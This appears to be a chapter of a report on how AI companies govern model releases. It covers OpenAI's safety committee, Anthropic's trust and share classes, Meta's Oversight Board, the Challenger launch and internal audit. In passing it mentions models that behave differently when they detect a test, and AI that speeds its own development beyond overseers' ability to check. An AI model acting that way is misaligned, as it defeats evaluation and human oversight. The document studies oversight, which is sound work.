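OpenAI's main internal check today is its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its four members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. That September the company reorganised it without him. The Decoder reported that Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and that management would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. Together with the full board, it gained the power to delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

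A year later the committee gained some outside backing. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the change in court, so OpenAI made commitments to them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised to put safety before financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend all the company's board meetings and see what that board learns about AI safety. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published, the committee can require extra safeguards and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

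On paper this is a strong veto. A state official with no shares in OpenAI can enforce the undertakings, so executives cannot drop them as easily as a company can rewrite its own safety framework. The committee's independence is weaker. According to Fortune, its other three members at the time also sat on OpenAI's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. Many of the people who supervise the company for the Foundation therefore also sit on the board they supervise.

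The committee also depends on employees for information. Caputo pointed out in 2024 that the chief executive controlled who sat on the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews test results. Yet the board, he wrote, relied on that panel to learn of dangers that might lead it to overrule the chief executive. If the panel dismissed a risk, the board might never hear of it. He also noted that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the crisis of 2023.

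No public record shows that the committee has ever delayed a release. When a reporter asked Kolter in late 2025 whether it had, he declined to say, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The delays to OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 may have been management's own decision. The lack of a public record is weak evidence of how effective the committee is. Executives who expect an objection may fix the problem before the meeting, so an effective committee might never have to use its veto, and neither would a committee that approves everything. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which kind it has, at little commercial cost, by publishing each year how many releases the committee had delayed or changed.

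Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a full member only of its own board and a non-voting observer on the company's. He also remains an adviser to the US government's AI testing centre, where he takes no part in work on OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. Christiano can question test results that most directors would have to take on trust, but only if management brings those results to the committee while there is still time to act on them.

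### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep shareholders from choosing all of the people who supervise management. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets its trustees elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors they could elect was to increase gradually. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic states that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". A trustee who displeases the company can therefore stay as long as the other trustees support them each year.

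The Trust was slow to use its power to choose directors. It gained the right to choose its first in the autumn of 2023 and did so the following May. It could choose a second from July 2024, but left that seat empty for months. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, describes the board in early October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The Trust had four of the seven seats, but one had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the Trust's directors could lose a vote to the executive they were supervising, even though the Trust had a majority of the seats.

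Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, describes how the company will be set up once it is listed. Votes are divided among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
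| T | The Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders' votes also decide who fills the board seats that the Trust does not. Based on the figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company, and each could give away nearly all of their own stake without losing a say in the controlling vote. If most of them cannot agree, their special share follows the votes of the Class A shareholders. The special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

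Neither the Trust nor its trustees can forbid a release outright. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and they can replace directors, but a release may be complete before a new director has reviewed it. Their most direct influence comes from approving some of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but these reports need not coincide with a release. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain other steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

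The board is closer to the release decision. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust chose both. Neither they nor the four current trustees, who include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist, made their careers in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That would matter less if the Trust had technical staff who reported to the trustees rather than to management.

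Shareholders have always had some way to overrule the Trust. Under the original design, a large enough majority of them could change its powers without the trustees' consent, as protection against trustees who went badly wrong. Critics complained that Anthropic had not published the terms, and on 22 October 2026 Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the Trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed. The filing four days later answered much of this complaint by making the division of votes public, so investors can now tell who would win a dispute. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. But the public still cannot tell what the trustees saw before a particular release, or whether they have ever objected to one.

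If Anthropic's trustees replaced directors to stop a release, the founders would need employees' support to defeat the trustees. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in 2023, though they had no formal vote, and more than 90% of them sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees might judge differently because many joined out of worry about AI, but they also own shares, which could give them a financial reason to favor the release.

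### Founder control at Meta and xAI

At some other developers, one person can overrule everyone else. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman of Meta. He controls around 60% of the shareholder votes because each of his special shares carries ten votes, so he can remove directors who try to stop him from releasing a model. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram and has no authority over models.

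Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, which shows how little protection the legal form gives when the founder no longer wants it. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, acquired xAI in February 2026. A few weeks earlier, people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI restricted the feature after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and a British regulator opened an investigation. If anyone inside xAI had the power to stop the feature earlier, they either did not use it or did not succeed.

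Founder control can also make a company more careful, because a founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss is free to hold back a profitable model. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for its own arrangement, saying in the passage KSL quotes that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founder control protects a company from impatient investors, but not from founders who are wrong. Anthropic's arrangement is safer than Meta's in this respect, because a founder at Anthropic has to persuade several others and the founders do not choose most of the directors.

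### What twelve companies have written down

Few companies have told the public as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. Only three companies described a board committee that oversees risk, and only one described an additional oversight body outside the board.

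Many of the frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision and who, if anyone, has a veto. Companies often write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which commits them to nothing. Only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which employees outside a project check whether it follows the company's rules.

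AI companies could improve their governance by adopting practices that their rivals already use. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of its rivals on every criterion would score 75% on governance, compared with 20% for the typical company. On risk analysis, it would score only 39%. Companies have decades of experience in setting up risk committees, but nobody yet knows very well how to measure the danger of a frontier model.

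These scores measure what companies wrote down, which can differ from what they do. A company may have a chief scientist who can stop a release without a formal veto, or a committee that looks strong on paper but never meets. Even so, written rules matter most when people disagree. An engineer who finds something alarming the evening before a launch should already know who can postpone it.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

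On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers who worried about launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold knew whom to tell. NASA planned to launch the next morning, and the forecast was for freezing weather. Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, sealed their joints with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping. Its engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber. In a conference call, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest flight so far.

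Thiokol effectively had a veto, because one of the NASA managers on the call said he would not launch against its advice. But he also said the advice appalled him, and another asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. One told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers then decided without the engineers to reverse the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

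Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the disaster that a contractor normally had to show its rocket was ready to fly. That night, he said, the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". They couldn't, because nobody had flown the seals in such cold. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' objections.

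A later calculation shows how much the burden of proof mattered. Using records of earlier flights, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated that the seals had about a 13% chance of failing catastrophically at 31°F (−1°C), roughly the temperature at launch, and about a 2% chance at 60°F (16°C). Waiting for a warm day would therefore have reduced the risk by 11 percentage points. That is worth doing if a disaster is more than about nine times as bad as a delay, and it was obviously far worse than that. But at a 13% risk the seals would probably have held, so engineers who had to prove that the seals would fail were bound to lose the argument.

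The same thing can happen with AI models, because tests seldom prove that a model is dangerous. They may show that it sometimes finds serious flaws in software, or that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Ambiguous results like these lead to a release if the objector has to prove danger, and to a delay if the developer has to prove safety. Some frameworks and researchers favour a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, with evidence for each step. According to Stelling and colleagues, the developer may argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

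If the developer bears the burden of proof, a reviewer who demands certainty could refuse every model, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm. The standard of proof has to be a level of risk the company will accept, preferably expressed as a number, and it has to be set before anyone sees the results. All twelve companies in the 2025 comparison scored below 25% on defining such a level. Without one, people who disagree about a model can also disagree about how much evidence is enough, and the more powerful side will usually decide.

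The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less familiar account of the disaster in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers did not knowingly gamble with lives. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had come to regard damage to the seals as normal because the shuttle kept surviving it. In her account, the engineers' charts on the night before the launch were unconvincing by the standards that both organisations had used until then. If Vaughan is right, a sound burden of proof that evening would not have been enough, because the standard itself had already slipped. AI developers run a similar risk each time they release a model with a known weakness and nothing terrible happens.

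### Making a veto usable

Both launches went ahead because it was easy to pressure the Deployment Safety Board and the engineers at Thiokol into consenting, or to proceed without their consent. A company should therefore require written approval for each major release from someone outside the product team, and build that requirement into the systems that make a model available. Management should have to make the case that the model is safe, against a standard it cannot change during the review.

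Reviewers also need independent access to the facts. At NASA, the objections reached only the level below the people who could have acted on them, and OpenAI's directors heard about the Indian tests by accident. Technical staff should be able to brief the board committee without executives in the room, and the committee could ask better questions if it had a small staff of its own.

People who object need protection too. Caputo would model it on that of independent government agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and whom the president can dismiss only for good cause. He proposes that the board should have to approve appointments to a company's safety teams, that executives should not be able to remove team members at will, and that a separate fund should pay them so that their salaries do not depend on the company's growth. He admits that these measures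 would slow the company down. They could also entrench incompetent staff, so the protection should cover dismissal for an honest objection but not for poor work.

A power to delay a release should be easy to use but expire quickly. If two members of a committee could hold up a release for two weeks, they would not have to choose between staying silent and openly fighting the chief executive, the choice OpenAI's directors faced. A longer delay should require a majority and written reasons. Without these limits, a director with ties to a competitor, or one who wants a concession on another matter, could abuse the power to keep a useful model off the market indefinitely.

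### Directors' duties and financial pressure

Many people doubt that any internal check can hold when enough money is at stake. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who is sceptical that arrangements like OpenAI's and Anthropic's can restrain the profit motive, and thinks the events of 2023 bore him out. Part of the doubt is legal, since directors have duties to shareholders and a long delay may cost shareholders a lot of money.

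Delaware law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to hold back a dangerous model, but does little to make them do so. It protects their decisions about how to balance profit against the company's public purpose if they are informed and have no personal stake. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People whom a release might harm cannot sue on this ground. OpenAI's undertakings are stronger in this respect because the attorneys general can enforce them on the public's behalf.

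Financial pressure is the more serious obstacle to stopping a release, and Kahn (2026) suggests in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that selling shares to the public may add to it. Anthropic's new shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but the company still has to meet its financial commitments. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the share sale at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. The cash and the sale proceeds would together cover less than a third of those commitments, so Anthropic needs large and growing revenue from its models. Some of its suppliers have also become shareholders. Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of stock, can influence Anthropic without a vote because it also supplies computing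 equipment and has offered finance to help pay for it.

Companies sometimes accept delays despite financial pressure. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in 2026 and delayed Astra while it was competing hard for customers. Even a company with enormous bills can evidently afford short delays. But OpenAI's executives announced those delays themselves. No frontier developer is publicly known to have gone through a long and expensive delay that its chief executive opposed.

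## Outside oversight bodies and what makes them independent

The people who could stop a release from inside a company mostly depend on it for their jobs, shares or board seats. Some companies have therefore set up outside oversight bodies, whose members review some of the company's decisions but don't work for it. Companies often call these bodies independent, a word that can refer to several separate facts, most of which an outsider can check. The table gives these facts for three examples: the external AI council that Google announced and closed in 2019, the research ethics committees that review studies on people, and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

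| Question | Google's AI council | US research ethics committees | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Google | The institution whose research they review | At first largely Meta, now the Board |
| Who can remove them? | Google | The institution | The Board's trustees, but not over how a member decides a case |
| Who pays? | Google | Usually the institution | Meta, through a trust |
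| Who sets the agenda? | Google | Federal rules, which list the studies that need review | The Board, within limits that Meta set |
| Do its decisions bind? | No | Yes | Yes on single posts, no on policy |
| Does it publish its reasons? | Google planned a summary report | No, it gives them to the researcher | Yes |

The first four rows concern independence, which is separate from power. A body can be independent but have no power, as a newspaper columnist does, and a director who owes their seat to the chief executive has power without being independent. Published reasons let outsiders judge whether a body has independence, power or both.

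The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes a similar checklist for organisations that test models inside AI companies. An evaluator should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with it or accept a reward that depends on the findings. These conditions do not rule out an ordinary fee.

### Designing an ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), sets out five choices a company has to make when creating an outside board: what the board is for, its legal form, who sits on it, how it decides, and what money and information it gets.

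The board's job could be modest, such as advising directors or interpreting the company's ethical principles. It could also commission outside tests, take reports of problems from worried employees, or even veto or delay a release. Schuett and colleagues warn that this extra layer of oversight may make staff less careful in their own checks.

The legal form of an oversight body is partly a trade-off between good information and protection from dismissal. Employees on an internal board hear what is going on, but management can dismiss them or close the board. A separate body is harder to get rid of, but it knows only what the company tells it, what is already public, and what its members can learn from staff. The company can mislead it without lying, by sending documents late or hiding the important page in a very long file.

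Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if its members choose their successors. They would allow members to be removed only for a special reason, such as misconduct, and never for how they voted. The boards they looked at had between 5 and 22 members, and none of the outside boards seemed to require full-time work.

Part-time members can still put pressure on a company by resigning. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, with two official meetings a year. In June 2022 it announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project, but the resignations also ended the board.

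### A council that fell and committees that can refuse

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and planned four meetings for that year. Many employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, who ran a conservative think tank, and critics also objected to a member who headed a drone company. A third member resigned. Google closed the council after little more than a week, before it had met or had a chance to disagree with the company.

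The council had almost no independence from Google, but the dispute was over its membership. If Google had taken public nominations, or had a separate committee choose the first members, the objections might have come up before the announcement. A body that a staff petition can bring down within days would also have trouble forbidding those staff to release their model.

Research ethics committees have far more authority. Under US federal rules, a committee can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and university or hospital officials cannot overrule a refusal. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites these committees as evidence that a veto can work in a dangerous field.

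The committees look weak when judged by who appoints them and who funds them. The institution chooses the members, and only one of them has to come from outside it. But legal force can evidently make up for some of this dependence. Researchers cannot keep a study off the agenda if the rules cover it, and an institution that ignores its committee can lose federal research money.

Some ethics committees that review medical research are businesses, and researchers can choose which one to pay. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent a made-up study of a surgical gel to three commercial committees. Two rejected it and one approved it. An AI company that could choose among competing reviewers would likewise need to find only the most lenient one.

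A more basic problem with the comparison is that the committees protect the people in a study, not those its results might later harm. Under US rules, they should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Much of the danger from AI comes from what people do with a model after its release, so a committee with the same remit would miss it.

Sahoo and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with military uses of AI, would put the veto at that later point. They would leave research and publication alone and let a committee block the transfer or deployment of a system on specified grounds, with a right of appeal. The design is sensible, but their model is weak evidence that it would work. With their default numbers, a chain of six organisations has only 13% of full power to enforce restraint, and they assume, rather than derive, that a veto raises this to 100%.

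### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the most complete trial so far of outside oversight at a technology company. Mark Zuckerberg announced the plan in 2018, when Facebook faced wide condemnation over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of user data and its own role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board now has 20 members from around the world, many of them lawyers.

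Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust so that it cannot take the money back after a decision it dislikes. It committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and by late May 2026 the Board had announced additional funding from the company. The trust protects money that Meta has already handed over, but Meta still decides whether to add more, which gives the Board at least some reason not to be too troublesome. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, from March 2026, a founding member of the Board writes that relying on Meta has not compromised its independence, but would prefer a fund that the whole industry pays into.

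The Board partly controls its own agenda. Users can appeal to it when they disagree with Meta about a post, and Meta can refer cases too, but a committee of Board members chooses which to hear. In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, with Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick guesses that the Board takes at most one case in 100,000. Klonick, who watched the Board's creation from inside Facebook, thinks critics make too much of the low rate, since many of the cases are plain errors that Meta is willing to correct.

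Meta must restore or remove a post when the Board rules that it should. It must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it may decline them. In 2023, for example, the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer on the Board, recalls that members waited anxiously, because Hun Sen could have thrown Facebook out of the country. Meta took the video down but refused the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months.

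*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Board, and the percentage is the Board's own count. It combines full and partial adoption, and gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a new policy for billions of people. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) calls the arrangement an "industry-leading model" and tracks 326 recommendations that the company had answered.

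Yoshino joined the Board caring mainly about whether its rulings were binding, but now thinks its recommendations have mattered more. For example, Meta began to label manipulated media after the Board took a case about an altered video of Joe Biden. This is a good argument for replying publicly to advisers' recommendations. The argument is weaker for model releases, because Meta will have to decide what to do about manipulated videos thousands of times and can improve its approach, while a company publishes a model's weights only once.

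Outsiders' assessments of the Board are mixed. Klonick reports that some of Meta's most senior people tried to kill the Board and later came to like it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the policy team. That could mean the Board's advice is good, or that it is easy for Meta to follow. In a 2022 review, Wong and Floridi credited the Board with making Meta's decisions more transparent and with being willing to overrule the company, but listed its limited jurisdiction and impact among its main weaknesses.

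Meta kept its most important decisions out of the Board's binding power, including product design, the algorithms that choose what users see, and the rules themselves. When the Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook would not answer seven of them at all, including the question of how its features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board later complained that Meta had acted hastily and published no assessment of the effect on human rights, but it could not reverse the changes.

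### The 2026 proposals

Members of the Board spent much of 2026 recommending its model to AI companies. They have an interest in promoting it because the Board would like to work for those companies. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported in July that none of the companies had publicly taken up the idea. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a summary of another Engadget report, states that some AI companies had privately shown interest but that Meta had so far declined to let the plan go ahead.

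In their July article, Yoshino and Lemos ask AI companies to set up bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasons. Companies could not take back their funding. Members would come from all over the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without good cause. Companies would have to reply publicly to both binding decisions and advice. Yoshino and Lemos find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust too secretive by these standards, and its trustees' one-year terms too short.

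They also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change to suit itself, and suggest international human rights law. That law would help the body judge a case in which a chatbot refused to discuss a government's crimes. But it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk for cyberattacks, so the body would need to get that limit from another source.

Suzanne Nossel, another member, made a narrower case in February in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, arguing that people who use Anthropic's model Claude should get an explanation when it refuses a request, and a way to contest its errors. She concedes that the Oversight Board's own powers are "sharply limited". In September, Nossel (2026) returned to what independent oversight of AI developers must get right in *Tying Tech to the Mast*. The title refers to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast before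 the Sirens could tempt him. A company would similarly have to give up some control before it had a profitable model to release.

The whole Oversight Board followed on 1 October with *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to the people building AI. According to Sina Finance's summary (2026), the Board called for overseers who have varied backgrounds, are independent of the companies they oversee and do not work in isolation.

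Many other people were calling for oversight at the time, without much coordination. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four more open letters, one of them from a project that Pielemeier's own organisation helps to lead. All four called for independent oversight, but few people signed more than one.

The proposals are weakest on how to get companies to join. Yoshino once hoped that other platforms would sign up to the Oversight Board, but he says they refused because they saw it as controlled by Meta, worried about confidential information, did not want to help a competitor look good, and could read its published decisions for free. Klonick, who talked to several platforms, heard a simpler explanation, that their reputations were not as bad as Meta's. Yoshino expects AI companies, too, to act only after a disaster. If the Board were starting today, he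 would have many companies fund it from the beginning, and would want more than one such body so that none became too powerful.

A voluntary board might also do harm by making a law seem unnecessary. Yoshino has seen no evidence that the Oversight Board slowed regulation, and points out that the European Union passed its Digital Services Act anyway. One law is weak evidence, but the objection still needs an example of a law that a company's board helped prevent.

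### Two weeks to judge a dangerous model

The Oversight Board mostly reviews posts that people have already published. Suppose a similar body had to judge a model before release. A company tells the body that a new model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. The company believes its safeguards are good enough and wants to release the model in two weeks.

The Oversight Board could probably meet the deadline. Its ordinary cases can take 90 days, but its rules allow it to decide urgent ones in 48 hours to 30 days. In December 2023 it decided two cases about the war between Israel and Hamas in 12 days. In those cases, though, Meta had already put the disputed videos back online, and the members could assess them by watching them, whereas nobody can tell that a model is dangerous by looking at it.

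The body would therefore need members who have found software flaws for a living, and a permanent technical staff who could start testing on the first day. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers ten AI models, but testing whether a model could break into a power company takes different skills from asking it about politics. In the podcast, the law professor Kevin Frazier doubts that any one body could have the knowledge for every big decision about AI. A separate panel for each kind of risk would be more realistic. The panel for this case might have three security specialists with no ties to the company or its rivals, and two members who know how hospitals or banks would cope with an attack.

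The Board's approach is harder to follow when secrecy is needed, because publishing full reasons could teach criminals how to use the AI model. The panel could publish its decision and the vote at once, with a short explanation, and keep the technical part sealed until software makers had fixed the flaws it described. Security researchers already do something similar, often giving a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw. Someone outside the panel, such as a judge or a second panel, should be able to read the sealed part, since otherwise nobody could discover a careless or corrupt decision. Members would also have to stay out of the stock market, because they could make a lot of money from knowing about a release in advance.

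The two weeks should begin only when the panel has a complete file and can test the version the company means to release, including its safeguards. Otherwise, the company could use up the time by answering slowly. The panel would also need the right to open a case itself, because a company could otherwise avoid review by deciding that its model isn't dangerous enough to need it.

Somebody must also decide in advance what happens if the panel doesn't finish in time. If one in ten models with an unfinished review would do serious harm, it is better to hold them back by default whenever that harm is more than nine times as bad as the delay, as it very likely would be here. An unresolved case should pass to another body after one short extension, so that the panel can't block a model by stalling. Meanwhile, the company could make the delay less harmful by giving access to a small group of people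 who defend computer systems.

The founding member writing in Just Security accepts that a body that waits for harm before acting is too slow for AI, and wants one with the mandate and resources to anticipate risks. Such a body would keep the Board's protections for members and its practice of giving reasons, but its daily work would be more like a testing laboratory's, with deciding cases a smaller part of it.

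### Whether an outside body can bind a company

The simplest way for a company to give an outside body legal power over its releases is a contract. Meta's obligation to obey the Oversight Board rests on one. The weakness of contracts, Schuett and colleagues point out, is that a company that breaks one usually has to pay compensation rather than do what it promised. An oversight body might not receive much, because it would lose no money if the company released a model against its ruling. A court can sometimes order a company to keep a promise not to do something, but the body would have to seek the order before the release.

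Rules built into a company's legal structure are stronger. Schuett and colleagues mention creating them through a special class of shares, like the one that lets Anthropic's trust elect directors, or through an amendment to the company's charter. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a charter can limit what the directors may do without someone else's approval. Since 2024, Delaware law has also let a company promise a shareholder not to take a particular step without the consent of a named person or body. An oversight trust that held a single share could therefore have a veto over releases. It would also need a veto over changes to that right, or the company could remove the right.

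All of these methods require the company's consent at the start, and few companies will want to give up so much. A law could impose the arrangement on all of them. In August 2026 a Lawfare podcast discussed an AI regulator that the White House might set up on the model of FINRA. FINRA is a private body that American stockbrokers have to join, and it can fine or expel them. It works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI overseer with similar powers might also have to leave final decisions to the government.

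## What overseers need to know and how they find out

An outside body with the legal power to stop a release may still not know when to use it. If it knows only what management tells it, it will usually approve whatever management describes. Suppose again that one model in ten is unsafe, and that management calls every model safe. The body then learns nothing about which models are safe, so it should approve every model if a wrongful release is less than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and refuse every model otherwise. But few companies would long tolerate a body that refused everything.

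A body could use its veto to get information by withholding approval until it has seen the test results. That works if its members know which results exist and notice when one is missing. In 2022, OpenAI's directors were free to ask about launches, but they did not know that ChatGPT was being launched.

Warnings also get lost on the way to the board. Suppose tests catch 80% of unsafe models, and each warning must pass through the tester's manager, a safety panel and the chief executive, with a 90% chance of getting through each stage intact. Only 73% of warnings would then reach the board intact, so even directors who never misread a warning would stop only 58% of unsafe models. Adding directors would not help, because they would all read the same summary, with the same mistakes. A separate route to the board that worked only half the time would raise that 58% to 69%.

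### How a warning gets lost

Anthropic's Risk Reports from 2026 show several ways in which evidence can weaken before it reaches anyone who might object. The reports address, among other questions, how much AI speeds up the company's own research. This matters because a company whose models help to build better models could develop them faster than overseers can check them. Outsiders know about the weaknesses mainly because Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examine material that most companies keep private, and other developers' reports may well be worse.

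Evidence can be poor from the start. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers to show much about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this conclusion on its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the report.

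A summary can also soften the evidence. Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close Anthropic was to the danger threshold it had set for itself, a factor of two.

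Evidence can also arrive too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025), so a review this slow may be published after the next model is released.

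Four channels can carry information around a management that loses, softens, delays or withholds it.

| Channel | What it can see | Whom it tells | What protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | In principle, everything inside the company | The board | A head whom the board appoints and can dismiss |
| Independent evaluators | What the developer agrees to show | The developer and, after redactions, the public | Money from elsewhere, and a contract that lets them publish |
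| Compulsory disclosure | What the developer has to write down | The public and state officials | Fines for omissions and false statements |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they come across at work | Superiors, officials, sometimes journalists | Laws against retaliation |

### Internal audit

Internal auditors report to an organisation's board rather than the managers whose work they check. Banks and listed companies have long employed them. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors at AI companies examine the models (whether danger tests measure what a model really does), the systems around them (access controls, monitoring, protection of the weights) and governance (who decides, and on what information).

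Auditing the models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and delays releases. Its findings also go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Auditing governance is cheap and its findings last longer, but a company can have excellent paperwork and still be unsafe. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-response policies in 2017, when hackers got in through a known flaw it had failed to patch.

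The most useful audit for a board with a veto would probably combine the two. An auditor could pick a past release and compare the raw test results, and each memo that followed, with what the directors finally read. This would show whether a summary had been softened, which more testing of the model would not.

In-house auditors know the company well and can read secret material without taking it outside, but outsiders may think the company can't judge itself impartially. An accounting firm looks more independent, though it may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and controls how much each of them sees. Anyone who joins the audit team from a technical team should have to wait before auditing controls they helped design.

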